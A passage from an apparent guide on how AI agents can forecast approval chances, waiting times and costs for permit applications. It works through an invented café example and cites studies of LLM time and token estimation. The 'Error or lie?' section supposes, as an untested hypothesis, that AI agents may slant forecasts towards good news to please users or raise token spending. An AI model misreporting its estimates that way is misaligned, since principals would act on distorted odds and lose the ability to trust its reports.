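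*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026), an earlier study, found larger errors on shorter tasks. It tested four models on 68 tasks that took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5 and GPT-4o overestimated their time roughly four- to sevenfold. The other two, both small open models, tended to guess too low, and their guesses had no clear relation to the actual times. Garikaparthi argues that models learn from their training text how long tasks take people, but have no information about their own speed, which depends partly on the hardware. GPT-5 also seemed to judge time by difficulty. In 11 pairs where the harder-sounding task was quicker, it picked the slower task only twice.

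Models' time estimates can be far too low for other kinds of work. In *How Long Will My Language Model Run?*, Molakalapalli, Wei and colleagues (2026) asked three models how long various computing jobs would run. For text generation, two open models' estimates were 90% and 99% too low on average. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better, but its average error was still 4.5 times that of a standard statistical model fitted to 32 past configurations. Giving Claude five past examples made it more accurate on some kinds of job and less accurate on others.

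People usually underestimate how long their own work will take. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would submit it. The 33 who finished during the study had expected to take 33.9 days on average, and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by then. Their forecasts were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did.

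Agents make the same kind of error as the students when they forecast their use of tokens, the word fragments by which companies charge for a model. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026), eight models estimated their token use on 500 software tasks before starting. All tended to guess too low, and the correlation between estimates and actual use was never above 0.39. At every step, an agent sends the model the whole record of its work so far, so the total grows much faster than the amount of new text. Cost also varies by chance. When a model tried the same task four times, the most expensive attempt cost on average about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases attempts at one task differed 30-fold.

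Agents remain too optimistic about cost partway through a task. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded complete runs by five models in four settings, then replayed each run step by step, asking the model either to give a range for how much more it would need to spend or to declare the task impossible. In all 20 combinations of model and setting, the estimates were too low more often than too high. When the models had used 60% of the budget on runs that went on to fail, they still predicted success more than 70% of the time.

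Although the warnings came late, stopping a run at the model's first warning that it was impossible would save 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed runs, according to Lin and colleagues. It would also end some runs that would have succeeded, lowering the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

An agent should start its estimates of time and tokens from a log of similar jobs rather than a fresh guess. The software should write the log, because agents are poor at judging how long they worked. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that Sol's estimates of how long a finished task had taken were typically off by 7% when it could see timestamps, and by more than fivefold when it had no time cues. If there is no log, a short trial may help. *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) describes using a cheap test run to predict what a new coding task will cost.

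### Minutes of work and months of waiting

An agent could overestimate how long its own work will take and still underestimate the wait for approval. Its training data includes many accounts of how long people take to fill in forms, so it may estimate an hour for a form that takes it five minutes. But the official will take just as long to read the form as if a person had filled it in. The agent can list its own steps, while its documents seldom mention causes of delay, such as a backlog or an official on leave.

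Published targets can add to the optimism, because they may not count all the time an application takes. Sweden's four-month limit for alcohol licences, for example, starts only when the application is complete. *Application Review Times* (2026), from the Canadian city of Medicine Hat, counts the days when city staff are handling an application separately from the days when the applicant has it back for corrections. An agent that looked only at staff time would leave out its own delays, including any days it spends waiting for the principal to measure or sign something.

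No published study appears to have tested agents' forecasts of permit waits, so the claim that agents underestimate these waits is only a hypothesis. Garikaparthi points out that models have no experience of outside delays such as a user's response time, but did not measure their forecasts of such delays. Molakalapalli and colleagues left out the time a job spends in the queue. BAGEN included a simulated warehouse with a budget in weeks as well as dollars, and the models were too optimistic there, but no official was deciding on an application. Agents could instead overestimate permit waits, since Buehler and colleagues found that people overestimated how long others would take. Until someone measures agents' forecasts, an agent should rely on the permit office's past waiting times.

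### What a record of waiting times looks like

US environmental reviews have unusually good public records. A federal agency must prepare an *environmental impact statement* before it goes ahead with a project that could seriously affect the environment, such as a major highway. These reviews take far longer than a café's permits, but they illustrate problems that an agent will meet in any office's records.

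For environmental impact statements finished in 2024, the median time from the official notice to the final statement was 2.2 years, according to the White House Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). An earlier edition, *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2017)* (2018), gives a median of 3.6 years and a mean of 4.5 years for 1,161 reviews.

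Comparing 3.6 years with 2.2 would exaggerate the improvement, because the older figure covers the time up to the agency's decision and the newer one only the time up to the final statement. The median time to the decision was 2.5 years for 2021 to 2024. An agent should check when an office starts and stops counting before it compares two waiting times or adds them up.

The mean is higher than the median because the waiting times are *skewed*. A review can finish at most a few years sooner than the typical one, but it can take decades longer. In the earlier edition, a quarter of the reviews took less than 2.2 years and a quarter took more than 6.0, including one that took 21 years and another that took 25.

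The median better represents a typical review, as the Council on Environmental Quality argues, but a developer who pays for every year of waiting should budget with the mean. If land and staff cost $1 million a year (an invented figure), the average cost over many reviews would be $4.5 million each, rather than the $3.6 million the median suggests. Neither the mean nor the median gives the odds of meeting a deadline, so a developer who needs the statement within two years should start from the share finished in that time, which was 41% in 2024.

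The choice of reference class matters as much for estimating time as for estimating the odds of approval. The median review time for 2010 to 2017 was nearly seven years at the Federal Highway Administration and about three at the Forest Service. *A hazard analysis of federal permitting under the national environmental policy act*, a study of 1,269 reviews, found that privately financed projects moved faster, while major construction projects and projects in states with restrictive environmental laws moved more slowly. For the café, the agent should look for past applications to serve alcohol outdoors, because neighbours may object to them more often and each objection takes time to answer.

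Waiting times can also change quickly. Honolulu's median wait for a new building permit fell by 40% in a year, to 2.5 months, according to Route Fifty's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026). The city had introduced a new online system and an AI tool meant to spare planners from reading incomplete applications. An agent using the previous year's records would have expected a wait of about four months. The *NEPA EIS Dashboard* (2026) lists eight changes to environmental review policy between July 2020 and September 2025, including a law that lets developers pay extra for a one-year review.

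### Counting applications that are still pending

An office's records of finished cases leave out the applications that have waited longest. The Council on Environmental Quality excluded reviews whose decision was still in preparation, on hold or not planned. In 108 cases an agency had completed the final statement but made no decision, and those statements had taken an average of five years. The students' average of 55.5 days is too low because it likewise omits four who had not finished when the records ended.

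Estimates based only on finished cases are most misleading just after a change in the rules. In June 2023, US law set a two-year deadline for environmental impact statements. Any statement that an agency began after that date and finished by the end of 2024 took at most about a year and a half. All the finished cases would therefore have met the deadline, even if most of the others later missed it. The Council on Environmental Quality recognizes this problem and suggests survival analysis, a set of statistical methods that also use unfinished cases.

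A *survival curve* shows what share of applications is still undecided after a given number of days. Suppose the café's licensing office has received ten comparable applications (invented figures). It decided five after 40, 55, 70, 90 and 130 days, and the other five have been pending for 30, 60, 80, 110 and 150 days. An agent that looked only at the five decided applications would report a median of 70 days and an 80% chance of an answer within 90 days.

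To draw the curve, the agent takes the decisions in order of waiting time, shortest first. For each one, it counts the applications that had waited at least that long and works out what share of them were still undecided afterwards. The height of the curve at any time is the product of the shares up to that time. Statisticians call this the Kaplan–Meier estimate.

| Day of decision | Applications that waited at least this long | Share left undecided | Height of the curve |
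|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 9 | 8/9 | 89% |
| 55 | 8 | 7/8 | 78% |
| 70 | 6 | 5/6 | 65% |
| 90 | 4 | 3/4 | 49% |
| 130 | 2 | 1/2 | 24% |

The application that has been pending for 30 days drops out of the count before day 40, because nobody knows yet whether it will still be pending then. The one pending for 60 days is included at days 40 and 55 but not at day 70. By day 90, the curve has fallen to 49%, so the chance of an answer within 90 days is 51%, not 80%. The median wait is 90 days, not 70.

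The method assumes the office will handle pending applications at the same pace as earlier ones that had waited as long. If a backlog is growing, the true waits will be longer than the estimate. With only ten cases, the curve is also very rough, especially at the right-hand end, where the last step depends on two applications.

This curve shows the time to any decision, including a refusal. To estimate the time to an approval, an agent must not treat refused applications as pending, since that would imply that the office might still approve them. If approvals and refusals take about equally long, the chance of approval by a given date is roughly the chance of any decision by that date times the approval rate. If refusals come much faster, the agent needs separate data on how long approved applications took.

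### Waiting for several offices at once

Applying to several offices at the same time is faster than applying to them one after another, but the project still has to wait for the slowest. Suppose an agent files two applications on the same day, and each independently has an even chance of approval by day 60. The chance that both are approved by day 60 is 25% (0.5 × 0.5). With four applications, it is about 6%. If the agent estimated "about 60 days" because each office typically takes 60 days, its estimate would usually be too low.

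If two offices' delays are independent, each office must have a 71% chance (the square root of 0.5) of being ready by a given date for there to be an even chance that both are. The agent should therefore use a date later than each office's median. If each office has a 50% chance of being ready by day 60 but the same holiday season slows both, their delays will tend to coincide, and the chance that both are ready by then will be between 25% and 50%.

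Adding up typical times can also give the wrong total when one application has to follow another. Suppose each of two offices independently takes 30 days in 60% of cases and 120 days in the rest. The median for each is 30 days, so adding the medians gives 60. But both offices will be quick only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), and the median for the two together is 150 days. Means do add up correctly, so if each office takes 66 days on average, the two together take an average of 132.

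### The café's deadline

The principal's deadline is 26 weeks (182 days) away. Suppose the landlord's consent and the food registration take the first 42 days, and she needs 20 days after the last approval to install the bar and train staff. If the agent files the other two applications on day 42, the offices have 120 days to approve them.

From the offices' records, the agent estimates that if the police grant the outdoor seating permit, it will arrive within those 120 days with a chance of 0.90. For the alcohol licence, the chance is 0.75. (These figures are invented, like the rest of the example.) If the two waits are independent, the chance of meeting the deadline is

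0.62 × 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.42

So the café has a 42% chance of succeeding on time, a 20% chance of getting its approvals too late, and a 38% chance of failing whatever the deadline. A principal who heard only the 62% chance of eventual approval might sign a lease on a plan that will probably miss its date. Dependence between the waits makes little difference here, because the limits used earlier for combining approvals put the chance of succeeding on time between 40% and 46%.

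The 0.75 has to include licences granted after a revision. Of 100 such cafés, 70 would get the alcohol licence at the first attempt and 12 at the second. If 85% of the first group and one in six of the second get it within 120 days, the total is 61.5 out of 82, or 75%. For the seating permit, the figure would be 0.90 if 95% of permits granted at the first attempt and half of those granted after a revision arrived in time.

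Revising therefore helps much less when there is a deadline. Being able to revise both applications raises the café's chance of eventually opening from 47% to 62%, but its chance of opening on time only from 38% to 42%. Extending the deadline could help more. If eight extra weeks raised the two timing chances to 97% and 92%, the café would have a 55% chance of opening on time.

### Simulating a longer plan

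The calculation above treats the first 42 days as fixed and has the agent file both remaining applications together. In reality, the landlord may answer next week or next month, and the seating application can go in as soon as he agrees. With more approvals, the possible orders and delays soon become too many to work out by hand. A simulation can handle them:

1. For each approval, draw at random whether it succeeds, whether it needs a revision and how long it takes, using past cases or the office's curve.
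2. Start each application on the day that everything it depends on is ready.
3. Add any work that has to follow the last approval, and record the opening date and the money spent.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and count how many runs meet the definition of success.

Three runs for the café might look like this, counting days from today.

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's consent | Day 20 | Day 10 | Day 35 |
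| Food registration | Day 40 | Day 30 | Day 50 |
| Seating permit | Day 90 | Day 130, after a revision | Day 120 |
| Alcohol licence | Day 135 | Day 170 | Refused twice |
| Café opens with wine | Day 155 | Day 190 | Never |
| Result | On time | Too late | Failure |

The agent can also count how often each approval arrived last. If the alcohol licence arrived last in most runs, saving a day on that application would usually bring the opening forward, and taking an extra day to perfect the seating application would rarely delay it.

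With 10,000 runs, chance variation in the simulation moves the result by only about one percentage point either way. The inputs are a much larger source of error, and more runs will not improve waiting times that the agent guessed. Because delays at different offices may be related, the simulation should also let them occur together, for example by including a busy season in some runs that slows every office.

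### What an attempt costs

The cost of an application includes official fees, drawings, any resubmission, AI model use, and whatever the principal has to pay while she waits. Model use is likely to be one of the smaller items. At list prices, runs in Ofengenden and Andriushchenko's main experiment cost on average about $4.50 with Sol, $13.50 with Fable and $18 with Astra. The runs lasted from a minute to more than a day.

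Bai and colleagues tested eight models and found that they generally used more tokens on tasks that none of them solved than on tasks that all of them solved. Asking an agent for a cost estimate also costs money. The estimate cost less than 6% as much as the task itself for GPT-5.2, but more than twice as much as the task for two older Claude models. For an application that takes a few dollars' worth of tokens, the principal would do better to set a spending limit than to ask for an estimate.

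Suppose the café's rent is €2,500 a month, and the principal starts paying it when the alcohol application goes in. The first application costs €1,700 in fees and drawings, and a second attempt costs another €1,000. If she gets the licence, she will buy €12,000 of bar equipment. Three possible outcomes show how much the wait affects the total cost.

| | Licence after two months | Licence after a revision, in six months | Refused twice, in six months |
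|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | €1,700 | €2,700 | €2,700 |
| Model use | €50 | €100 | €100 |
| Rent while waiting | €5,000 | €15,000 | €15,000 |
| Bar equipment | €12,000 | €12,000 | €0 |
| Total | €18,750 | €29,800 | €17,800 |

A slow refusal costs almost as much as a quick approval, and most of the money goes on rent. Before trying to save on fees, the principal could ask the landlord to start the lease only when the licence arrives, or she could open early and sell coffee indoors to cover some of the rent. The extra eight weeks that raised her chances from 42% to 55% would cost about €4,600 in rent if she needed all of them.

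### Settling the doubtful approval first

The principal can also save money by delaying purchases that would be useless without the licence. The first alcohol application costs €1,700, and 30% of first attempts fail and lead to a second at €1,000, so applying costs €2,000 on average. If she buys the bar equipment straight away, she spends an average of €14,000 in total. If she buys it only after the office grants the licence, which has an 82% chance, the average is

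2,000 + 0.82 × 12,000 = €11,840

The saving of €2,160 is the 18% chance of refusal multiplied by the price of the equipment. If she could resell the unused equipment for €8,000, a refusal would waste only €4,000, and waiting would save €720. She should budget for €14,000 rather than €11,840, because she will spend roughly €2,000 or €14,000.

Waiting to buy also has a cost. If having the bar ready in advance would let the café open 20 days sooner, those days are worth about €1,640 in rent, or €1,350 on average once the chance of refusal is included. Waiting saves her €2,160, so it is still cheaper by about €810. But buying early would give the licensing office 140 days instead of 120, and she may care more about the deadline than about the €810. She might get most of both benefits by ordering equipment she can cancel.

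The same reasoning can show which of two applications to make first when the project needs both. Suppose they cost *a* and *b* and have chances *p* and *q* of success. Making the first one and continuing only if it succeeds costs *a* + *pb* on average, while the opposite order costs *b* + *qa*. The first order is cheaper when

*a* / (1 − *p*) < *b* / (1 − *q*)

Applications that are cheap or likely to fail should therefore go first. If the seating application costs €500 and has a 10% chance of failure, its ratio of cost to chance of failure is €5,000 (500 / 0.10). The alcohol application's ratio is about €11,100 (2,000 / 0.18). The seating application should go first because it costs much less, even though the alcohol application is more likely to fail.

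The rule ignores time, however. Waiting for the police before applying for the alcohol licence would save €200 on average, because there is a 10% chance that it would avoid spending €2,000. If the police took two months, the delay would cost €5,000 in rent. The café's agent should file both applications as soon as it can, and the principal should hold off only on the bar equipment.

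## Reporting the estimate to the principal

The café's principal has to decide whether to sign a lease. The agent now has approval rates, waiting times, costs and several combinations of them, which is more than she can use. The agent should report only the few figures that affect her decision.

US intelligence analysts have a similar problem, because they write for officials who must act on uncertain forecasts. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence that is also known as ICD 203, tells them to put the main message first, separate information from assumptions, and name developments that would change their judgement. For a task that needs approvals, a report along these lines would give:

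- the outcome and the date, in the words of the definition of success
- the probability of reaching that outcome by that date
- the range of likely dates and costs, including the cost of failing
- the base rate and its source
- the approval most likely to fail, and why
- what the agent controls and what it does not
- what the principal must do
- the next point at which to stop or go on.

A principal who has the base rate and its source can check the estimate herself. If 23 of 40 similar cafés opened and the agent gives hers a 90% chance of opening, she can ask what makes her café so different.

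Under ICD 203, analysts should also explain what would follow if an assumption proved wrong. The café's 62% chance of eventually getting all four approvals depends on the assumption that 40% of refused alcohol applications succeed after a revision. If none did, the chance would fall to 53%. If the 40% is a guess, the agent should say so, because a principal can't tell a guess from a recorded rate when both appear as percentages.

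### Words and numbers

In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped write it, recalls in the CIA's *Words of Estimative Probability* that an official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant 65%, and the official had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

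Later research found the same problem with everyday words such as "likely" and "unlikely". *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) cites a large literature showing that people differ considerably in how they read these words.

ICD 203 and the UN's climate panel, the IPCC, both address this by giving each phrase a numerical range, but their ranges differ. Here is how each would describe the café's chances.

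| Outcome | Chance | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can open and sell coffee indoors | 84% | Very likely (80–95%) | Likely (66–100%) |
| Gets everything eventually | 62% | Likely (55–80%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |
| Opens with everything within 26 weeks | 42% | Unlikely (20–45%) | About as likely as not (33–66%) |

If an agent reports that success is "likely", the principal needs to know which scale the agent used, and even then can't tell whether it meant 56% or 79%. Readers also tend not to follow a scale they can't see. In a study covering 24 countries, Budescu and colleagues (2014) found that people took the IPCC's phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. Printing the numerical range beside each phrase brought readers' interpretations closer to the intended meaning.

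The agent should give the café's principal the number it has already calculated, because she has to weigh her chances against €2,500 a month in rent and a word would be less precise. Some analysts dislike such numbers. A contributor to The Cipher Brief calls the seven-step scale restrictive and cumbersome, and describes debates over "likely" and "very likely" that made no difference to the customer. That may be true of a phone call about a fast-moving crisis.

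A report should also keep the probability separate from the strength of the evidence. ICD 203 forbids analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, since "we have high confidence that approval is likely" could easily sound like near-certainty. Confidence levels can also be as vague as probability words. The National Intelligence University notes that many US estimates in the early 2000s, including the flawed 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, stated confidence levels without defining them. An agent can avoid the problem by describing the evidence, as in "67%, based on eight decisions by this office and the regional approval rate".

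### Does admitting uncertainty cost trust?

A developer might worry that a principal will stop trusting an agent that admits it is unsure. Van der Bles and colleagues tested this worry in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a figure, others saw the figure with a range, and others saw it with a sentence saying that the true number could be somewhat higher or lower.

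On a seven-point scale, average trust in the number was 4.52 when the text mentioned no uncertainty, 4.31 with a range and 3.51 with the sentence. Only the sentence lowered trust significantly. Across four pooled experiments, a range slightly lowered trust in the number and barely affected trust in its source. The sentence lowered trust in the number more than three times as much as a range did.

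In the fifth experiment, 1,531 people read an article about unemployment on the BBC News website. Those who saw "between 3.7% and 4.1%" beside the 3.9% rate noticed the uncertainty, but trusted the figure and the statisticians about as much as other readers did.

The researchers also found that adding the word "estimated" did not make people see a number as more uncertain, so a principal learns little more from "an estimated 42%" than from "42%". Halving or doubling the range around a figure made little difference to how uncertain people thought it was. An agent that gives a wide range should therefore explain the range's practical consequences, for example that the slow end would cost another €10,000 in rent.

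These experiments concerned present facts from official sources, whereas an agent reports forecasts. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2021) found that numerical ranges had similarly small effects on trust in Covid-19 statistics, including projections. But people may judge an AI agent differently from a statistics office.

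### When people trust a model too much

With language models, the greater danger may be that people trust them too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people judge answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o. Each person saw 40 questions, each with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct.

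On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 was right 55% of the time and PaLM2 50%, and people generally overestimated the models' accuracy. People were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. With the models' usual explanations, participants' AUROC was about 0.59 to 0.60, where 0.5 is guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants could not see, had AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. These probabilities therefore contained useful information about the models' mistakes that was missing from the explanations.

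Steyvers and colleagues then varied the wording and length of the explanations. People were most confident in answers where the model wrote that it was sure, less confident in those that began "I am somewhat sure", and least confident in those that began "I am not sure". GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, its short ones 34, and those with only the answer and a statement of confidence about nine. People trusted the long explanations most, though the extra text did not help them recognize errors.

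When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's judgements were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. The participants' own answers to the questions did not improve, perhaps because few of them knew enough to correct the model.

The models are old and the questions came from exams and quizzes, so the sizes of these effects may not apply to an agent's report today. The effect of length is still a good reason to keep the report to a page and attach the records. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested were far too confident, so an agent should report the recalibrated probability, not just match its wording to the model's confidence.

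### Error or lie?

A forecaster can also know the right number and report a different one. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl, 2002) covers 258 transport projects worth $90 billion. Of these, 86% cost more than estimated when officials decided to build, and the average overrun was 28%.

The researchers argued by elimination that the main cause was lying. If the errors came from poor data or bad luck, estimates should be too high about as often as too low, and they should improve with experience. They were mostly too low, and they had not improved in 70 years. Optimism would explain why they were low, but the researchers doubted that a whole profession could stay optimistic that long without learning. Incentives explain both the low estimates and the lack of improvement, because a low estimate helps a project win approval and forecasters are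 rarely penalized for being wrong.

Interviews by the planning researcher Martin Wachs support this explanation. Planners, engineers and economists told him that they had "cooked" forecasts to satisfy their superiors. But the sample was small, and Flyvbjerg and colleagues do not claim to have proved that lying is the main cause.

The argument from elimination has two weaknesses. First, people can keep underestimating how long their work will take despite long experience, as research on the planning fallacy shows, and a railway planner may wait ten years to learn whether an estimate was right. Second, honest estimates could still lead to overruns because of how projects are chosen. Suppose ten cities estimate their rail projects honestly, with random errors, and a government funds the three that look cheapest. Those three will tend to be the ones whose estimates were too low. Neither weakness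 accounts for what the planners told Wachs.

The published criticism was mostly about measurement. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui (2018) objected that comparing final costs with the budget at the decision to build exaggerates overruns. They preferred the later budget, set when the contract is signed, and said the sample was unrepresentative. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied in *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (2018). They agreed that the sample was unrepresentative but argued that this probably made overruns look smaller than they are. They defended the earlier budget because it is the one decision-makers relied on. That seems right for a principal too, because even an accurate estimate can't help her decide whether to sign the lease if it arrives after she has signed.

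Flyvbjerg's later work allows a larger role for honest error. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) says deliberate misstatement is likely to dominate in big projects under political pressure, though cognitive bias is probably present too. It quotes an engineer explaining low estimates: "if we gave the true expected outcome costs nothing would be built".

An AI agent could be biased towards good news even though it has no career to protect. Developers train models partly on people's ratings, and people may rate cheerful answers more highly. A company that charges by the token also earns more if the principal goes ahead. These are reasons to suspect that agents inflate their estimates, but they aren't evidence that agents do so. The overconfidence in the coding experiments could have had other causes.

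The principal can check the agent's estimate without knowing the agent's motives. She can ask which past cases it used, compare its earlier forecasts with what happened, and get a second estimate from an agent that will not do the work.

An agent should not misstate an estimate even for the principal's own good. Some public works forecasters told Wachs that they kept cost estimates low to make contractors save money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues reply that this can waste money by getting the wrong project built. An agent that reported a 42% chance as 25% to make the principal careful could likewise lead her to abandon a plan that was worth trying.

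### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how its models should behave. OpenAI released a new version built around five values on 29 October 2026, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One value is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is strengthening people's ability to understand and choose for themselves.

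An earlier version of OpenAI's Model Spec, released in October 2025, recommended expressing uncertainty because it reduces the impact of mistakes (OpenAI, 2025). It also asked models to give users the information they need to make their own decisions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice.

Anthropic's equivalent for its Claude models is *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). Its account of honesty includes being "calibrated", as Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A summary by another writer, also titled *Claude’s Constitution*, adds that Claude should be free of "epistemic cowardice", or giving vague answers to avoid controversy. The summary also quotes Anthropic as saying that excessive caution is as real a risk as harm or dishonesty.

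Both companies' guidance therefore supports giving the café's principal the 42% estimate, even if she hoped for more. But these documents describe how the companies want their models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", according to KIberblick's *OpenAI's Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026). Even an honest model can be badly calibrated, because it may sincerely report a 90% chance for tasks that succeed a third of the time, so a principal still needs the model's track record to judge how reliable its estimates are.

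### Hedging too much

The principal learns nothing from a report that approval is "possible but not guaranteed" and that the chance depends on many factors, because this is true of almost every application. An agent that reports this way can avoid being clearly wrong, but ICD 203 tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements in order to minimize the risk of being wrong.

Moving every estimate towards 50% is a less obvious form of hedging, and the Brier score may hardly reveal it. An agent that believes the chance is 62% but reports 50% should expect a score of 0.250 instead of 0.236. That small difference could still change a decision. If a principal would gain *G* from success and lose *L* from failure, going ahead pays on average when

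*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*)

A principal who stands to gain €40,000 or lose €50,000 needs a chance of success above 56% to come out ahead on average. At 62%, going ahead is worth €5,800 on average, but a principal who was told 50% would turn it down.

An agent that is unsure of its estimate should still report a single probability, along with a range. The evidence on the alcohol licence gives a 67% chance of approval, but the office's true approval rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 91%. For a single application, the principal should use 67%, because that figure already averages over the possible rates. The range shows her that more records could change the estimate considerably. If the agent reported only the range, she would have to choose a number herself, with less information than the agent has.

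A caveat is worth including if it affects what the principal should do, as in "The neighbours may object, so ask them before you sign." A warning that rules may change is useful only if the agent has found a proposed change and can say how it would affect the café.

### Two reports on the invented café

Here is a poor report on the invented café, using one of the agent's real results:

> There is an 84% chance that you will be able to open your café. Food registration should be straightforward, and the office will probably grant the alcohol licence, which can take as little as two months. The applications are complete and professionally presented, so we are in a strong position. Processing times vary, and approval is never guaranteed. You may want to seek professional advice before proceeding.

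Each sentence is defensible, but together they would mislead the principal. The 84% is the chance that she can sell coffee indoors, but she asked about a café with wine and outdoor tables. Two months is a best case. She would not learn what she could lose from a refusal, or that she needs to do anything herself.

The 1987 prospectus for the Channel Tunnel between Britain and France contained a similar mistake on a larger scale. It described 10% as a reasonable allowance for unforeseen construction costs, but the tunnel cost twice the forecast. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the prospectus presented the best possible outcome to investors who would take it for an average one.

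A better report would be:

> Your café has a 42% chance of opening within 26 weeks with wine and outdoor tables, for no more than €40,000. The chance rises to about 55% if you can wait eight weeks longer, and to 62% with no deadline. There is an 84% chance that you will at least be able to sell coffee indoors, and a 16% chance that you will not be able to open at all. City records show that 23 of 40 earlier cafés (58%) got the same four approvals and opened. The alcohol licence is the approval most likely to fail, with an 18% chance of refusal even after one revision, and the main risk is that neighbours object. The alcohol application, bar equipment and rent while you wait will cost about €19,000 if the licence takes two months, or €30,000 if it needs a revision and takes six. A final refusal after six months would cost about €18,000, provided you have not yet bought the equipment. I control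 the forms, the drawings and how quickly we answer questions, but the landlord, the food office, the police and the licensing office make the decisions. Could you ask the neighbours whether they would object before you sign the lease? You will also need to measure the pavement, and to check and sign each application. The next decision comes in about six weeks, when the landlord and the food office should have answered. That is the last point at which stopping is cheap, because rent starts when the alcohol application goes in.

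The better report is much longer than the poor one, and longer text can make readers more confident whether or not they have good reason to be. The 42% estimate comes first so that a principal who reads only one sentence will see it. The calculations and the list of 40 cafés can go in an attachment.

The report contains no recommendation when the agent does not know how large a loss the principal could bear. If she has told the agent, it can add what the figures imply for her.

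### One report, two decisions

Suppose Maria and David each receive this report about the same premises. Maria has savings and would be content to run a coffee shop. David has borrowed money for a wine bar and must start repaying it after 26 weeks. The table shows what each outcome would be worth to them over the first two years, compared with not trying.

| Outcome | Chance | Maria | David |
|---|---|---|---|
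| Everything within 26 weeks | 42% | +€40,000 | +€40,000 |
| Everything, but later | 20% | +€30,000 | −€40,000 |
| Opens without wine, outdoor tables or both | 22% | +€5,000 | −€50,000 |
| Never opens | 16% | −€10,000 | −€10,000 |
| Average | | +€22,300 | −€3,800 |

Maria should probably go ahead, unless losing €10,000 would ruin her. David should turn the plan down as it stands, although he would gain as much as Maria if everything went well. If he had read the poor report and taken its 84% as the chance of opening the wine bar on time, he would have expected to gain €32,000 on average.

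The better report also shows David what he could negotiate. Most of his potential losses come from paying for the premises while he waits or after a refusal. If the landlord let him leave without penalty, and the bank delayed his repayments until he had the licence, a late opening or a partial one might each cost him only €10,000. The plan would then be worth €11,000 to him on average, even though the chances of approval would be the same.

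## Updating the estimate and checking it against outcomes

The report to the café's principal put the next decision about six weeks away, when the landlord and the food office should have answered. If both say yes, the chance of eventually getting every approval rises from 62% to 66% (0.90 × 0.82 × 0.90), and the chance of opening within 26 weeks rises from 42% to 45%. If the landlord says no, both chances fall to zero.

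Two approvals add only four points because the agent already expected them. An agent's current estimate should equal the average of the estimates it might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Here there was a 93% chance that both approvals would come through, raising the estimate to 66%, and a 7% chance that at least one wouldn't, dropping it to 0%. The weighted average is about 62%, the original estimate. A good estimate will therefore often rise slightly and occasionally drop sharply, and a run of small rises doesn't show that the agent started too low.

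A request for changes usually lowers the estimate. If the licensing office turns down the first alcohol application and invites another, the chance of a licence drops from 82% to the 40% the agent assumed for a second attempt, and the chance of getting everything falls to 32%. But a request for one missing page is much less serious than an objection to the opening hours, so the agent should look up what followed similar requests.

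### What silence means

Suppose the alcohol application is still undecided 90 days after filing. In the office's records (invented again), 30% of the applications that it later granted were undecided at that point, and 60% of those that it later refused. Of 1,000 applications like the café's, the office would eventually grant 820 and refuse 180. By day 90, 246 of the 820 and 108 of the 180 would still be waiting. The chance of a licence is now

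246 / (246 + 108) = 69%

The lack of a reply has lowered the estimate by 13 percentage points. In general, the agent multiplies the old odds by the share of eventually granted applications that are still waiting at this stage, divided by the same share for eventually refused ones. That ratio is 0.5 here.

The office has to decide by day 120 for the café to open on time. The agent estimated earlier that 75% of eventual licences arrive by then, and 70% have arrived by day 90, so only 5% (41 of the 820) arrive in between. The chance of getting the licence in time has therefore fallen from about 62% to 12% (41 out of 354). It would be 51% with the eight extra weeks the principal considered earlier, so she should be negotiating for them now.

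Real data on agent-written pull requests show the same effect. Qi and colleagues found that maintainers had merged 57% of the performance fixes that were no longer open. Half of the merges came within an hour, but only 22% of the rejections did. After a week, 6% of the merges and 26% of the rejections were still to come. A forecaster who starts at 57% should therefore lower the estimate to about 46% after an hour without a decision and to 23% after a week.

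In 37 of those late rejections, the coding agent Devin closed its own proposal after more than seven days without activity. No human had commented on 26 of the 37. Leaving all 37 out would raise the 23% to about 30%. Closing proposals automatically after a week also prevents an agent from learning whether a maintainer would have replied in the second week.

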